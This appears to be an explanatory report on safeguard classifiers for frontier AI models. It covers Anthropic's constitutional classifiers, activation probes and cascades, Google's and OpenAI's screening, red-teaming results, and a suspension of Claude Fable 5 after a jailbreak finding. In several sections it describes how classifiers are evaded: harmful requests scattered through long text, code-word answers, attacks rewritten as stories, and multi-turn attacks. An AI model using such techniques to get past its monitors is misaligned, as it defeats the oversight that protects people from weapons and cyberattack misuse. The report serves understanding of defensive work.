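# Safeguard classifiers on frontier AI models: what providers screen, whom it affects and what it costs

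## What is a safeguard classifier, and what happens when it blocks a request?

A safeguard classifier is a separate AI system that runs alongside a large AI model and judges whether a user's request, or the model's answer to it, falls in a category the provider restricts. When the classifier flags something, the provider's software can stop the answer or pass the request to a weaker model. Providers put classifiers on their strongest models because those models can give real help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Most users ask about neither and rarely notice the classifiers.

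Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes its own classifiers in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) as smaller automated systems that detect a request for a restricted task or a harmful output. Many of them are language models themselves. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), they are Claude models that engineers have either instructed with a prompt or trained further for the job, and several can watch one conversation at once, each for a different kind of harm. (Cheaper designs, which read the main model's internal activations instead of the text, also exist.)

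The importance of this surrounding software is clearest when a provider sells one model in two forms. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Mythos has the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic kept this arrangement for their successors, which it announced on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

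### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer attaches the source code of an online shop to a conversation with Fable and asks the model to find security holes. Along with the question, the model receives the earlier turns of the conversation, the attached files, and anything the application adds from web searches, connected services or its memory of past chats. The classifiers check all of this, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A block can therefore come from text the programmer did not type and may never have seen, such as sample attack code on a web page the model fetched.

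If a classifier flags the input, the request can end before the model produces any text. Otherwise the model begins its answer, and classifiers can still intervene while the text is streaming to the user, since a harmless-looking question can lead to a harmful reply. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Refusals and fallback*, warns that a block may arrive halfway through an answer and tells developers to discard the partial answer. In IBM's *Anthropic launches most powerful AI model yet, with new safety guardrails*, IBM researcher Kush Varshney described "guardian models on either side" of the main model.

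A real-time classifier can also trigger milder steps than blocking. In its 2025 account, Anthropic describes a system that adds instructions to the main model's prompt when a user seems to be seeking spam or malware, so that the model answers more carefully.

Providers can also examine stored traffic after the model has answered. Use of the Fable models requires Anthropic to keep data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In one method, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, the company summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account. This can reveal, for example, an automated influence campaign whose individual messages all look innocent. The analysis happens too late to block an answer, but it can lead to action against the account.

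### Other ways of saying no

Developers also train models to decline certain requests themselves. The two kinds of refusal may look alike in a chat window, but software can tell them apart. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text, whereas a classifier's block ends the response with a machine-readable stop reason, "refusal". Input that fails a validation check produces an error code instead. Used broadly, the word "refusal" covers both a classifier's block and a model's own refusal.

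A classifier screens individual requests and answers, while an account ban follows an investigation into a pattern of violations and shuts out the whole account. Identity checks come before both. An organisation shows who it is and what work it does through a verification programme, and the provider may then relax some of the screening.

These measures overlap in practice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company considers "a range of account trust signals" as it refines the safeguards on its Opus models, the tier below Fable. The same words sent from two accounts may therefore get different results.

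### Refusal, fallback or pause

What the user sees after a block depends on the settings and on the category the classifier flagged. The simplest outcome is a refusal, which developers who call the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) get by default. They receive an empty or cut-off answer, usually with a label for the policy area. There are labels for cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and everything else. The response counts as a success rather than an error, so a company that monitors only for errors will not notice the block.

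A fallback sends the blocked request to another model, usually a less capable one. In Anthropic's own applications this happens automatically unless the user turns it off. For Fable 5.2, flagged cyber requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5. The user sees a notice of the switch and the name of the model that wrote the answer. API customers have to set up fallbacks themselves. They can let Anthropic choose the substitute or list up to three models in order of preference.

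After a fallback, later messages often go to the weaker model too. In the apps, the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. Even then, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Anthropic advises editing the message before retrying. For API customers who use the built-in fallback, the system sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that took over, and does so for about an hour. This avoids an attempt that would probably fail, but harmless follow-up questions can also go to the weaker model.

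The substitute model does not always answer either. It has its own safeguards, and if it is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal. If the classifier interrupts a streamed answer partway through, the substitute continues from the partial text. If the developer requested the answer in one piece, the substitute starts from the beginning.

If automatic switching is off, the conversation pauses when a request would otherwise have gone to a weaker model. The user can then edit the message and try the stronger model again, or choose to send the same message to the weaker one. This choice may matter to someone who would rather rephrase a question than get a poorer answer.

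Some blocked requests are not passed to a second model. The main example is distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers or reasoning to copy its abilities. One sign is a prompt that asks the model to write out its internal reasoning word for word. Anthropic blocks such requests outright on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Its practice on Fable seems to have changed. At the June launch, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) listed distillation among the requests that Fable 5 passed to Opus 4.8, but the developer guide, in a version from September or later, recommends no fallback for attempts to extract reasoning.

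### Dual use and the detection threshold

Requests are hard to sort because much dangerous work looks like useful work. Knowledge or a task is dual use when it serves both legitimate work and harm. A company's security staff scan its code for weaknesses to repair them, and an attacker runs the same scan to find a way in. In biology, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. The request alone often does not show who is asking or why, and Anthropic points out that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

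A classifier therefore estimates how likely it is that the provider's rules restrict a request. It usually gives each request a score, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold chosen by the provider. The table shows the four possible results for an invented set of 10,000 requests, 100 of which are restricted.

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Rules restrict the request (100) | Correct block: 95 | Miss: 5 |
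| Rules allow the request (9,900) | False positive: 198 | Correct pass: 9,702 |

In this example the classifier blocks only 2% of permitted requests, but about two thirds of its blocks are mistakes because permitted requests are so much more common than restricted ones. Suppose the provider lowers the threshold, and the classifier then catches 99 of the 100 restricted requests but blocks 5% of the permitted ones. It stops four more restricted requests and wrongly blocks 297 more permitted ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a single miss can do, so a provider screening for biological weapons will accept many more wrongful blocks than one screening for spam.

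Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it blocks out of caution. When it restored public access to Fable 5 after an interruption, Anthropic said it had made this margin larger for Fable's cyber classifiers than for earlier models. With a larger margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company can adjust the margin later without changing the main model.

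### False positives and intended blocks

A false positive is a request that the classifier blocks even though its own rules allow it. Many legitimate users run into blocks that are not false positives. For example, a bank may hire a penetration tester to break into its systems and report how it was done. Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5 list penetration testing and the development of exploits (programs that take advantage of a security hole) as high-risk dual use. Anthropic knows that this is everyday work for security professionals, but expects to block it until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Blocking the tester is therefore what Anthropic intended, and the table counts the request as a correct block.

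A system administrator might instead ask for help reading server logs after a break-in. The same rules count log analysis and incident response as benign, so blocking this request is a false positive. Neither the tester nor the administrator meant any harm, but neither gets the work done with Fable. Overblocking is the wider term for blocking legitimate work, whether by mistake, as with the administrator, or because the rules deliberately cover it, as with the tester.

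The outcome is less certain for the programmer with the web shop. Anthropic classes looking for weaknesses that other widely available tools can also find as low-risk dual use, a category in which it expects to allow many requests but still blocks a large fraction. Finding a flaw that other widely available models would miss falls under the high-risk rules. Whether the request is blocked may therefore depend on how well hidden the flaw is, which the programmer cannot know beforehand.

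Anthropic does not always distinguish mistaken blocks from intended ones. Its August 2026 post on biology defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope. But the post also says that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and it calls the resulting blocks of legitimate users false positives too. Under the stricter definition, a student whose ordinary biology question fell back to Opus in June met an intended block. The post reports that biology-related fallbacks later dropped by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to exempt many benign uses and then retrained it on new data, so the drop reflects narrower rules as well as any gain in accuracy.

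The remedies also differ. Better training data can reduce false positives, and user reports help the provider find them. A more accurate classifier would still block the penetration tester, who needs the provider either to change its rules or to vet the tester and relax the screening. Because blocks like the tester's follow the provider's rules, they don't count as false positives, so a provider can truthfully report a low false positive rate while its classifiers block a lot of legitimate work.

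### How providers price the use of a model

A block can also change what a customer pays, because developers pay by the token and the price per token depends on the model. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Input tokens are everything the model reads, including files and the earlier conversation, and output tokens are what it writes. Anthropic's *Pricing*, which already includes the November release, lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Opus 5.5 costs half as much for both. A task with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $1.00 on Fable 5.2 and $0.50 on Opus 5.5.

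In a long conversation, the model reprocesses the whole history at every turn. A developer can avoid paying full price each time by using a prompt cache, which stores the processing of earlier text for reuse. Storing text on Fable 5.2 for five minutes costs $10 per million tokens, somewhat more than ordinary input, but reading it back costs only $0.20 per million. For a conversation of 200,000 tokens, that is $2.00 to write the cache and $0.04 for each later turn that reads it. Each use renews the five minutes at no extra charge. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the five minutes are counted from the start of a request, so if an answer takes four minutes to stream, the next request has to start within about one minute.

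A prompt cache can be used only by the model that created it. If a classifier blocks the next message in that long conversation and the request falls back to another model, that model cannot use Fable's cache. It has to process the full 200,000 tokens and write its own cache. Anthropic offsets this cost with a credit in most cases, but it does charge for some of the blocked requests themselves.

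## How do the classifiers work, and how much computing do they add?

Classifiers add computing because a second system has to process text that the main model already handles. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two designs. The first, from 2025, added nearly a quarter to the computing needed to run the main model. The second, from January 2026, added about 1%, mainly because the classifier that needs more computing now processes only a small part of the traffic.

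### Written rules and synthetic examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first design, which Anthropic's safeguards researchers built to resist jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of writing prompts that gets round a model's safeguards. The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field. With one, someone without expertise could get help at every step of a long process such as making a weapon.

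The researchers began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. The version for chemical weapons, for example, restricts buying or purifying controlled chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry and cleaning products. A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for each category. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and wrapped some of them in known jailbreak techniques. The researchers added harmless text from contractors and trained a smaller Claude model on the whole collection. They can change what the classifier covers by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining, without first collecting real conversations about weapons.

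Including examples from the list of permitted topics in the training data improved robustness by more than 40%. The researchers set the blocking threshold by checking how often the classifier stops harmless requests. A classifier that mistakes school chemistry for weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to stay usable, so it misses more attacks.

The 2025 system had two classifiers. The input classifier assessed whether the conversation was harmful. The output classifier used only the answer, and after every token it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the stream. By then the user had already seen the earlier part of the answer, and in a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 produced harmful text before the stop.

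The model with classifiers refused over 95% of attacks of kinds that the researchers had kept out of the training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7%.

The researchers estimated this last figure by counting the tokens in 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat application and applying the list prices of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the classifier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the larger main model. The average exchange had about 19,300 input tokens and 607 output tokens, so the input classifier processed about 97% of the tokens the classifiers handled. Nearly all the extra cost came from processing the user's side of the conversation, including files and history, a second time with the smaller model.

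### Judging the question and the answer together

Screening questions and answers with separate classifiers leaves a gap that attackers can exploit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that did so. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text and has the main model reassemble them. In the other, the model answers in code words or metaphors, so the answer looks harmless when read without the question.

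These tricks also make the main model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but it answered 49% correctly under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The loss varies a lot between attacks, and a better disguise might reduce it.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It checks the prompt first, then reads the answer in small batches as the main model writes it. If the main model reassembles a request that was split into pieces, the result appears in the text the classifier is reading. Code words are also easier to recognise, because the prompt often explains them. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training.

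The newer system needed about 50% more computing than the two-classifier system. It used a model the size of Claude Haiku to read the answers, where the earlier system had used a smaller one.

To compare the systems, Anthropic paid outside testers to attack them, a practice called red-teaming. The testers had to find one method to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Testers found 13 such attacks on the two-classifier system in 695,000 attempts, and 2 on the exchange classifier in 226,000, which is roughly half the rate. The two systems guarded different Claude models, though the researchers think this made little difference.

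### A cheap first check

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running an expensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The cost is easy to work out:

**added cost = cost of the first stage + share escalated × cost of the second stage**

In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage model uses about a third as much computing as the better second-stage model would use on the same traffic, and it escalates about 10% of that traffic to the second stage. If running the second-stage model on all traffic takes 1 unit of computing, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half as much.

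A classifier that uses little computing makes more mistakes, but in a cascade its false alarms do little harm because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. A miss is more serious because an exchange the first stage doesn't flag never reaches the second. The researchers therefore set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data.

This system used 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier. By the formula, the cascade accounts for a factor of about 2.3, and the rest came from newer classifier models and more efficient software. The first stage still had to read everything, so it used about 77% of the remaining computing. Any large further saving would have to come from that stage.

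### Reading the main model's activations

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it passes the text through its layers. Normally these numbers are discarded after use. A probe is a very cheap classifier that reads them instead of the text. The linear probe in Anthropic's system multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

**probe score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b**

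Here the a's are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A positive score suggests harmful content, and a negative score suggests harmless content. A standard formula can convert the score into a probability.

A probe adds little computation because it uses activations that the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, where the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or some 21,000 times as many. However, a probe requires access to the main model's internal activations and has to be trained for that particular model.

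The probe is hard to train because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe must produce a score after every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one later turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm during the shared opening. The researchers changed the training so that the tokens with the highest scores count most. The probe can then score the opening as harmless without penalty, while a confident alarm in a harmless conversation still counts heavily as an error.

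They also averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a block. In live use, a running average has the same effect and needs less memory. Both changes helped, as did reading every layer rather than a few.

On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. But the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers.

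The final system uses the probe twice. The probe first monitors every exchange as the main model writes. When its score passes a threshold, the Haiku-based classifier reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the two scores:

**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

If the probe gives an exchange a moderately suspicious score of +2 and the classifier gives it a harmless score of −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, slightly on the harmless side. If the classifier's score were +1 instead, the final score would be +1.55. Whether the system blocks the exchange in either case depends on the final threshold.

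### What the final system costs

The table gives the results Cunningham and colleagues report for the four systems. Their "last-generation" system is a new version of the two-classifier design from 2025, and the computing it uses is set to 100 as the baseline.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Vulnerabilities found / attempts | Production traffic refused |
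|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last generation, two classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The formula explains the drop in the last row. The cascade's compute was 27.8, which is 0.43 times the compute needed to run its second stage on all traffic, so that full run would take about 64. The final system replaces the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute, and it escalates about 5.5% of traffic. Its compute is then 0 + 0.055 × 64 = 3.5, the figure in the table.

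The researchers advertise a 40-fold saving in computing for the final system, but this is relative to their own exchange classifier, whose compute figure is 150. Compared with the two-classifier system, the saving is about 29-fold. Even that is not a direct comparison with the early 2025 system, because the new version used different classifier models, rules and thresholds. The new version refused 0.073% of traffic, whereas the original raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

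Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) reports that the classifiers add roughly 1% to the main model's computing for traffic on Claude Opus 4. The 2025 figure of 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage when it runs beside a model that needs more computing, so part of the drop may come from the change of model. Both percentages measure computing, not list prices.

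The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about one request in 2,000. The researchers measured it by running the system in the background on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points. The drop is about a third when compared with the last-generation system in the table, and the two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one. The rate includes correct refusals, so it is not strictly a false positive rate.

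The evidence on robustness is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. None of them found a method that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. But if the final system were only as robust as the last-generation one, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none, if finds are independent. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. This is better evidence for judging whole exchanges than for ranking the three systems.

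The testing conditions also changed for the last two systems, when the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave the testers sample questions with marking guides. The bounty also missed some jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

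Some failures came from software bugs rather than inaccurate classifiers. In the 2025 tests, one apparent universal jailbreak worked because a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm. The 2026 researchers also found bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system.

### Google's probes

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for another kind of misuse, cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that look for cyberattack requests in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They studied only inputs, so their probes would not catch an answer that turns harmful later. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

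Long prompts were the hardest problem. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, and a few harmful lines in a million tokens of code barely change the average. The basic linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts. Using the highest score instead finds the harmful lines, but a long harmless prompt is more likely to contain a high score by chance. One probe of this kind caught every attack hidden in a long prompt but wrongly flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

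The probe that the researchers selected for further tests falls between these extremes. It calculates a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. It didn't need long prompts in training, and including them would have raised training costs 22-fold. Prompt length may also affect Anthropic's results, because Cunningham and colleagues cut the conversations in their offline comparison of probes to 20,000 tokens, while Google's long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000.

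Google's cascade lets through exchanges that the probe scores low, flags those it scores high, and has a full language model decide the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. But the margins of error are wide and often overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

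Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and they wanted to block almost no harmless coding requests. This weighting gave the selected probe an error of only 2.6%, even though it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another AI model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. Flash missed 14% and 21% respectively. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

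### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage screens for topic. In April 2025 it added what it called a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" for biological and chemical threats to its o3 and o4-mini models, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models*. For GPT-5, a fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns biology, and a classifier that uses more computing examines it only if it does, according to OpenAI documentation quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack, so it can pass an ordinary biology question without a second check.

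In the cascade formula, the share of traffic OpenAI escalates is roughly the share about biology. That share may be small for a general chat service but could be nearly all traffic for a biotechnology company. The more compute-intensive classifier would then run on almost every request from that company, so the cascade would save little computing. Those requests would not necessarily be blocked. The advantage of filtering by topic is that an attacker has to hide the subject of the conversation as well as its purpose.

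OpenAI also relies on training. It trained the GPT-5 models to give as much help as its rules allow, which can mean answering in general terms. OpenAI considers a choice between answering and refusing a poor fit for biology and cybersecurity, where added detail can make a safe answer dangerous.

### How topic coverage changes the numbers

All of Anthropic's figures above come from narrow weapons topics. The 23.7% and 0.38-point figures are for classifiers that cover only chemical weapons. With a different set of rules for CBRN weapons, the same improved method refused about 1.74% of production traffic. An earlier prototype, tuned mainly for robustness, refused about 44%. The 2026 systems also screen for CBRN weapons but refuse less than 0.1%, so better classifiers and different thresholds can outweigh the effect of covering more topics.

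An average over all traffic is also a poor measure of how classifiers affect people who work near a restricted topic. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on everyday chemistry conversations and found that they blocked an additional 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The false positive rate was 1.5% on easier chemistry exam questions and 26% on the very hard chemistry questions in GPQA. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. This is a good reason to use a cascade, because a provider can run a larger second-stage model without adding too much computing if that model processes only a few percent of the traffic.

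Cybersecurity is harder to separate from ordinary work because so many people use these models to write code. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14% of short, harmless security questions. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of the coding prompts and 6.7% of the security questions. A provider that adds cyber screening should therefore expect more suspicious traffic at the first stage and more legitimate requests near the threshold at the second.

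Broader coverage would probably add only modestly to computing. If it raised the share that Anthropic's probe escalates from 5.5% to 25% and nothing else changed, the added computing would rise from about 1% to about 4.5% of the main model's, still far below the 23.7% of 2025. The refusal rate is harder to predict because it depends on both what the new rules forbid and how accurate the classifier is. Anthropic published its 0.05% refusal rate five months before it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so that rate can't be assumed to apply to Fable 5.

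## What do Anthropic's classifiers cover, and why does coverage differ between its models?

Anthropic's classifiers cover four main subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of competing AI models, and distillation. How much of each subject they cover depends on the model. Anthropic says in its developer guide that it sets safeguards separately for each model and category, based on the model's capability. A model that is stronger in a field should therefore have more of that field screened.

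The two newest Opus models, for example, have different biology classifiers. Claude Opus 5 has only the narrow weapons screening of earlier models, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's, which send dual-use questions about virology or toxicology to Opus 5. A virologist who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may see little improvement on those questions, since Opus 5 still answers many of them.

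### From a narrow list to whole fields

For a long time, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a small set of questions about biological weapons and similar topics, and they began blocking cyber requests later. According to Anthropic's June 2026 launch post for Fable 5, Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. The models that followed evidently had them, since the company's first scheme for relaxing cyber screening covered Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*.

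The larger change came with "Mythos-class" models, Anthropic's name for a new tier above Opus in capability. Anthropic released the first, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, but only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. It held off on a public release until it thought its safeguards were strong enough. Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to everyone, launched on 9 June with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic's apps sent all flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

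Anthropic made these classifiers broad on purpose. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus 4.8 as a result. Anthropic later explained the choice in its post on biology, estimating that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology or hacking.

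Anthropic designed the Fable 5 cybersecurity classifiers to cover offensive work in general. A Mythos-class model can do more than write exploits. It can also carry out other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network, finding its weak points and moving from one machine to the next, and a classifier that recognised only exploit code would miss them. Anthropic then ran the model on four sets of cyber tasks with fallback switched off, including one in which the model had to gain control of the Firefox browser. Fable 5 made no progress on any of them. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in these tests, so the result is evidence of broad coverage but little evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

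### The cyber rules

Anthropic published a detailed list of its cyber rules after Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July. The list divides cyber work into four categories, and Anthropic warns that it may revise them.

| Category | Examples | Intended result on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, denial-of-service attacks, hiding from security software, removing stolen data from its owner's devices | Block all |
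| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, password attacks, escaping from a virtual machine, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, research on the dark web, finding flaws that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
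| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, log analysis, security training | Allow |

On Fable 5, the first two categories have the same result for different reasons. Anthropic prohibits the first category because it helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. Whether work in the second category is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a classifier that reads only the conversation cannot check either.

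The first category also includes some ordinary defensive work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading security software and moving data out of a network to test whether their own alarms go off. It still prohibits both on Fable 5 because they are common in real attacks and can do great damage.

The classifiers can treat closely related tasks differently. Taking malware apart to see how it works counts as benign, while debugging malware is prohibited. An analyst who asks what a captured sample does should get an answer, but the classifiers should block her request if she asks Fable to repair the sample so that it runs in her test lab. Security assessments of power-grid controls, telephone networks and payment systems are high-risk work because of their targets, even if the owner orders them.

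Anthropic argues that finding vulnerabilities mostly helps defenders, who cannot repair flaws they do not know about, and points out that the US government takes a similar view of responsible disclosure. It therefore blocks the automatic generation of exploits but tries to allow the search for flaws, unless a flaw is so complex that normally only top experts would find it. If many widely available models can already find a flaw, Anthropic sees more benefit than risk in letting Fable find and fix it.

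A task can thus become less sensitive even though Fable has not changed. Anthropic makes a similar point about Log4Shell, a software vulnerability, when it explains how it grades jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, it would have given attackers something new. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so a model that finds it today adds nothing. The same reasoning underlies Anthropic's rule on vulnerabilities.

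The rule is hard to apply because the request alone does not show how well hidden a flaw is. The classifier can run again once the model starts to describe a flaw, but it would still have to estimate whether another model could have found that flaw. This uncertainty may be one reason Anthropic's safety margin includes so much low-risk work.

Some online misconduct falls outside the cyber rules, including fraud and scams, cheating in games, solving captchas, web scraping and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic screens for some of these with other classifiers and does not consider others harmful. For example, the cyber rules prohibit an email that tricks the reader into installing malware, but an email that only asks for money falls under the fraud rules. Anthropic also does not try to stop users from extracting Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives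 before a conversation, because it publishes those itself.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On Friday, 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over Fable 5's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities despite its classifiers. In one case, the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the vulnerability.

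The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with the government and Amazon. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and another developer's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work. On this view, the researchers had reached tasks within the safety margin but not the capabilities that set Mythos apart.

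This is good evidence that the particular output was not very dangerous, but it does not show whether the same technique would have worked on harder targets, where Fable's advantage over other models is greatest. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the conclusion. However, it reports that researchers at the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

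Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic does not describe the classifier as a formal condition for lifting the controls, though the order of events makes a connection likely. The published boundary between safe and dangerous work hardly changed, but the new classifier blocks more harmless requests near it during routine coding and debugging.

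The government approved restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own platforms.

The dispute also showed Anthropic that developers and governments had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, so it began work on a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. The sum gives a provisional level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is classed as informational and not scored further. Anthropic says other models could do the same things as in the Amazon finding, so the finding would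 probably rank at or near the bottom. A government that judged the finding differently might object to the scale for that reason.

In September, Anthropic partly loosened its safeguards with Fable 5.1. According to the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests and risks), the safeguards should block the same risky dual-use exchanges as on Fable 5, but they allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5's safeguards already allowed this, though they screen for vulnerability scanning in binaries, the compiled form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic gives no reason for the distinction, but a plausible one is that a program's owner normally has the source code, while an outsider often has only the binary. Access to source code is an imperfect test of ownership, since anyone can read open-source code.

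### The biology and chemistry rules

In the launch post, Anthropic justified broad biology screening by saying it was no longer certain that its earlier approach of blocking a small selection of weapons questions was enough. It was concerned that well-resourced actors might use its models for highly risky research, and it said the models had become much better at real scientific work.

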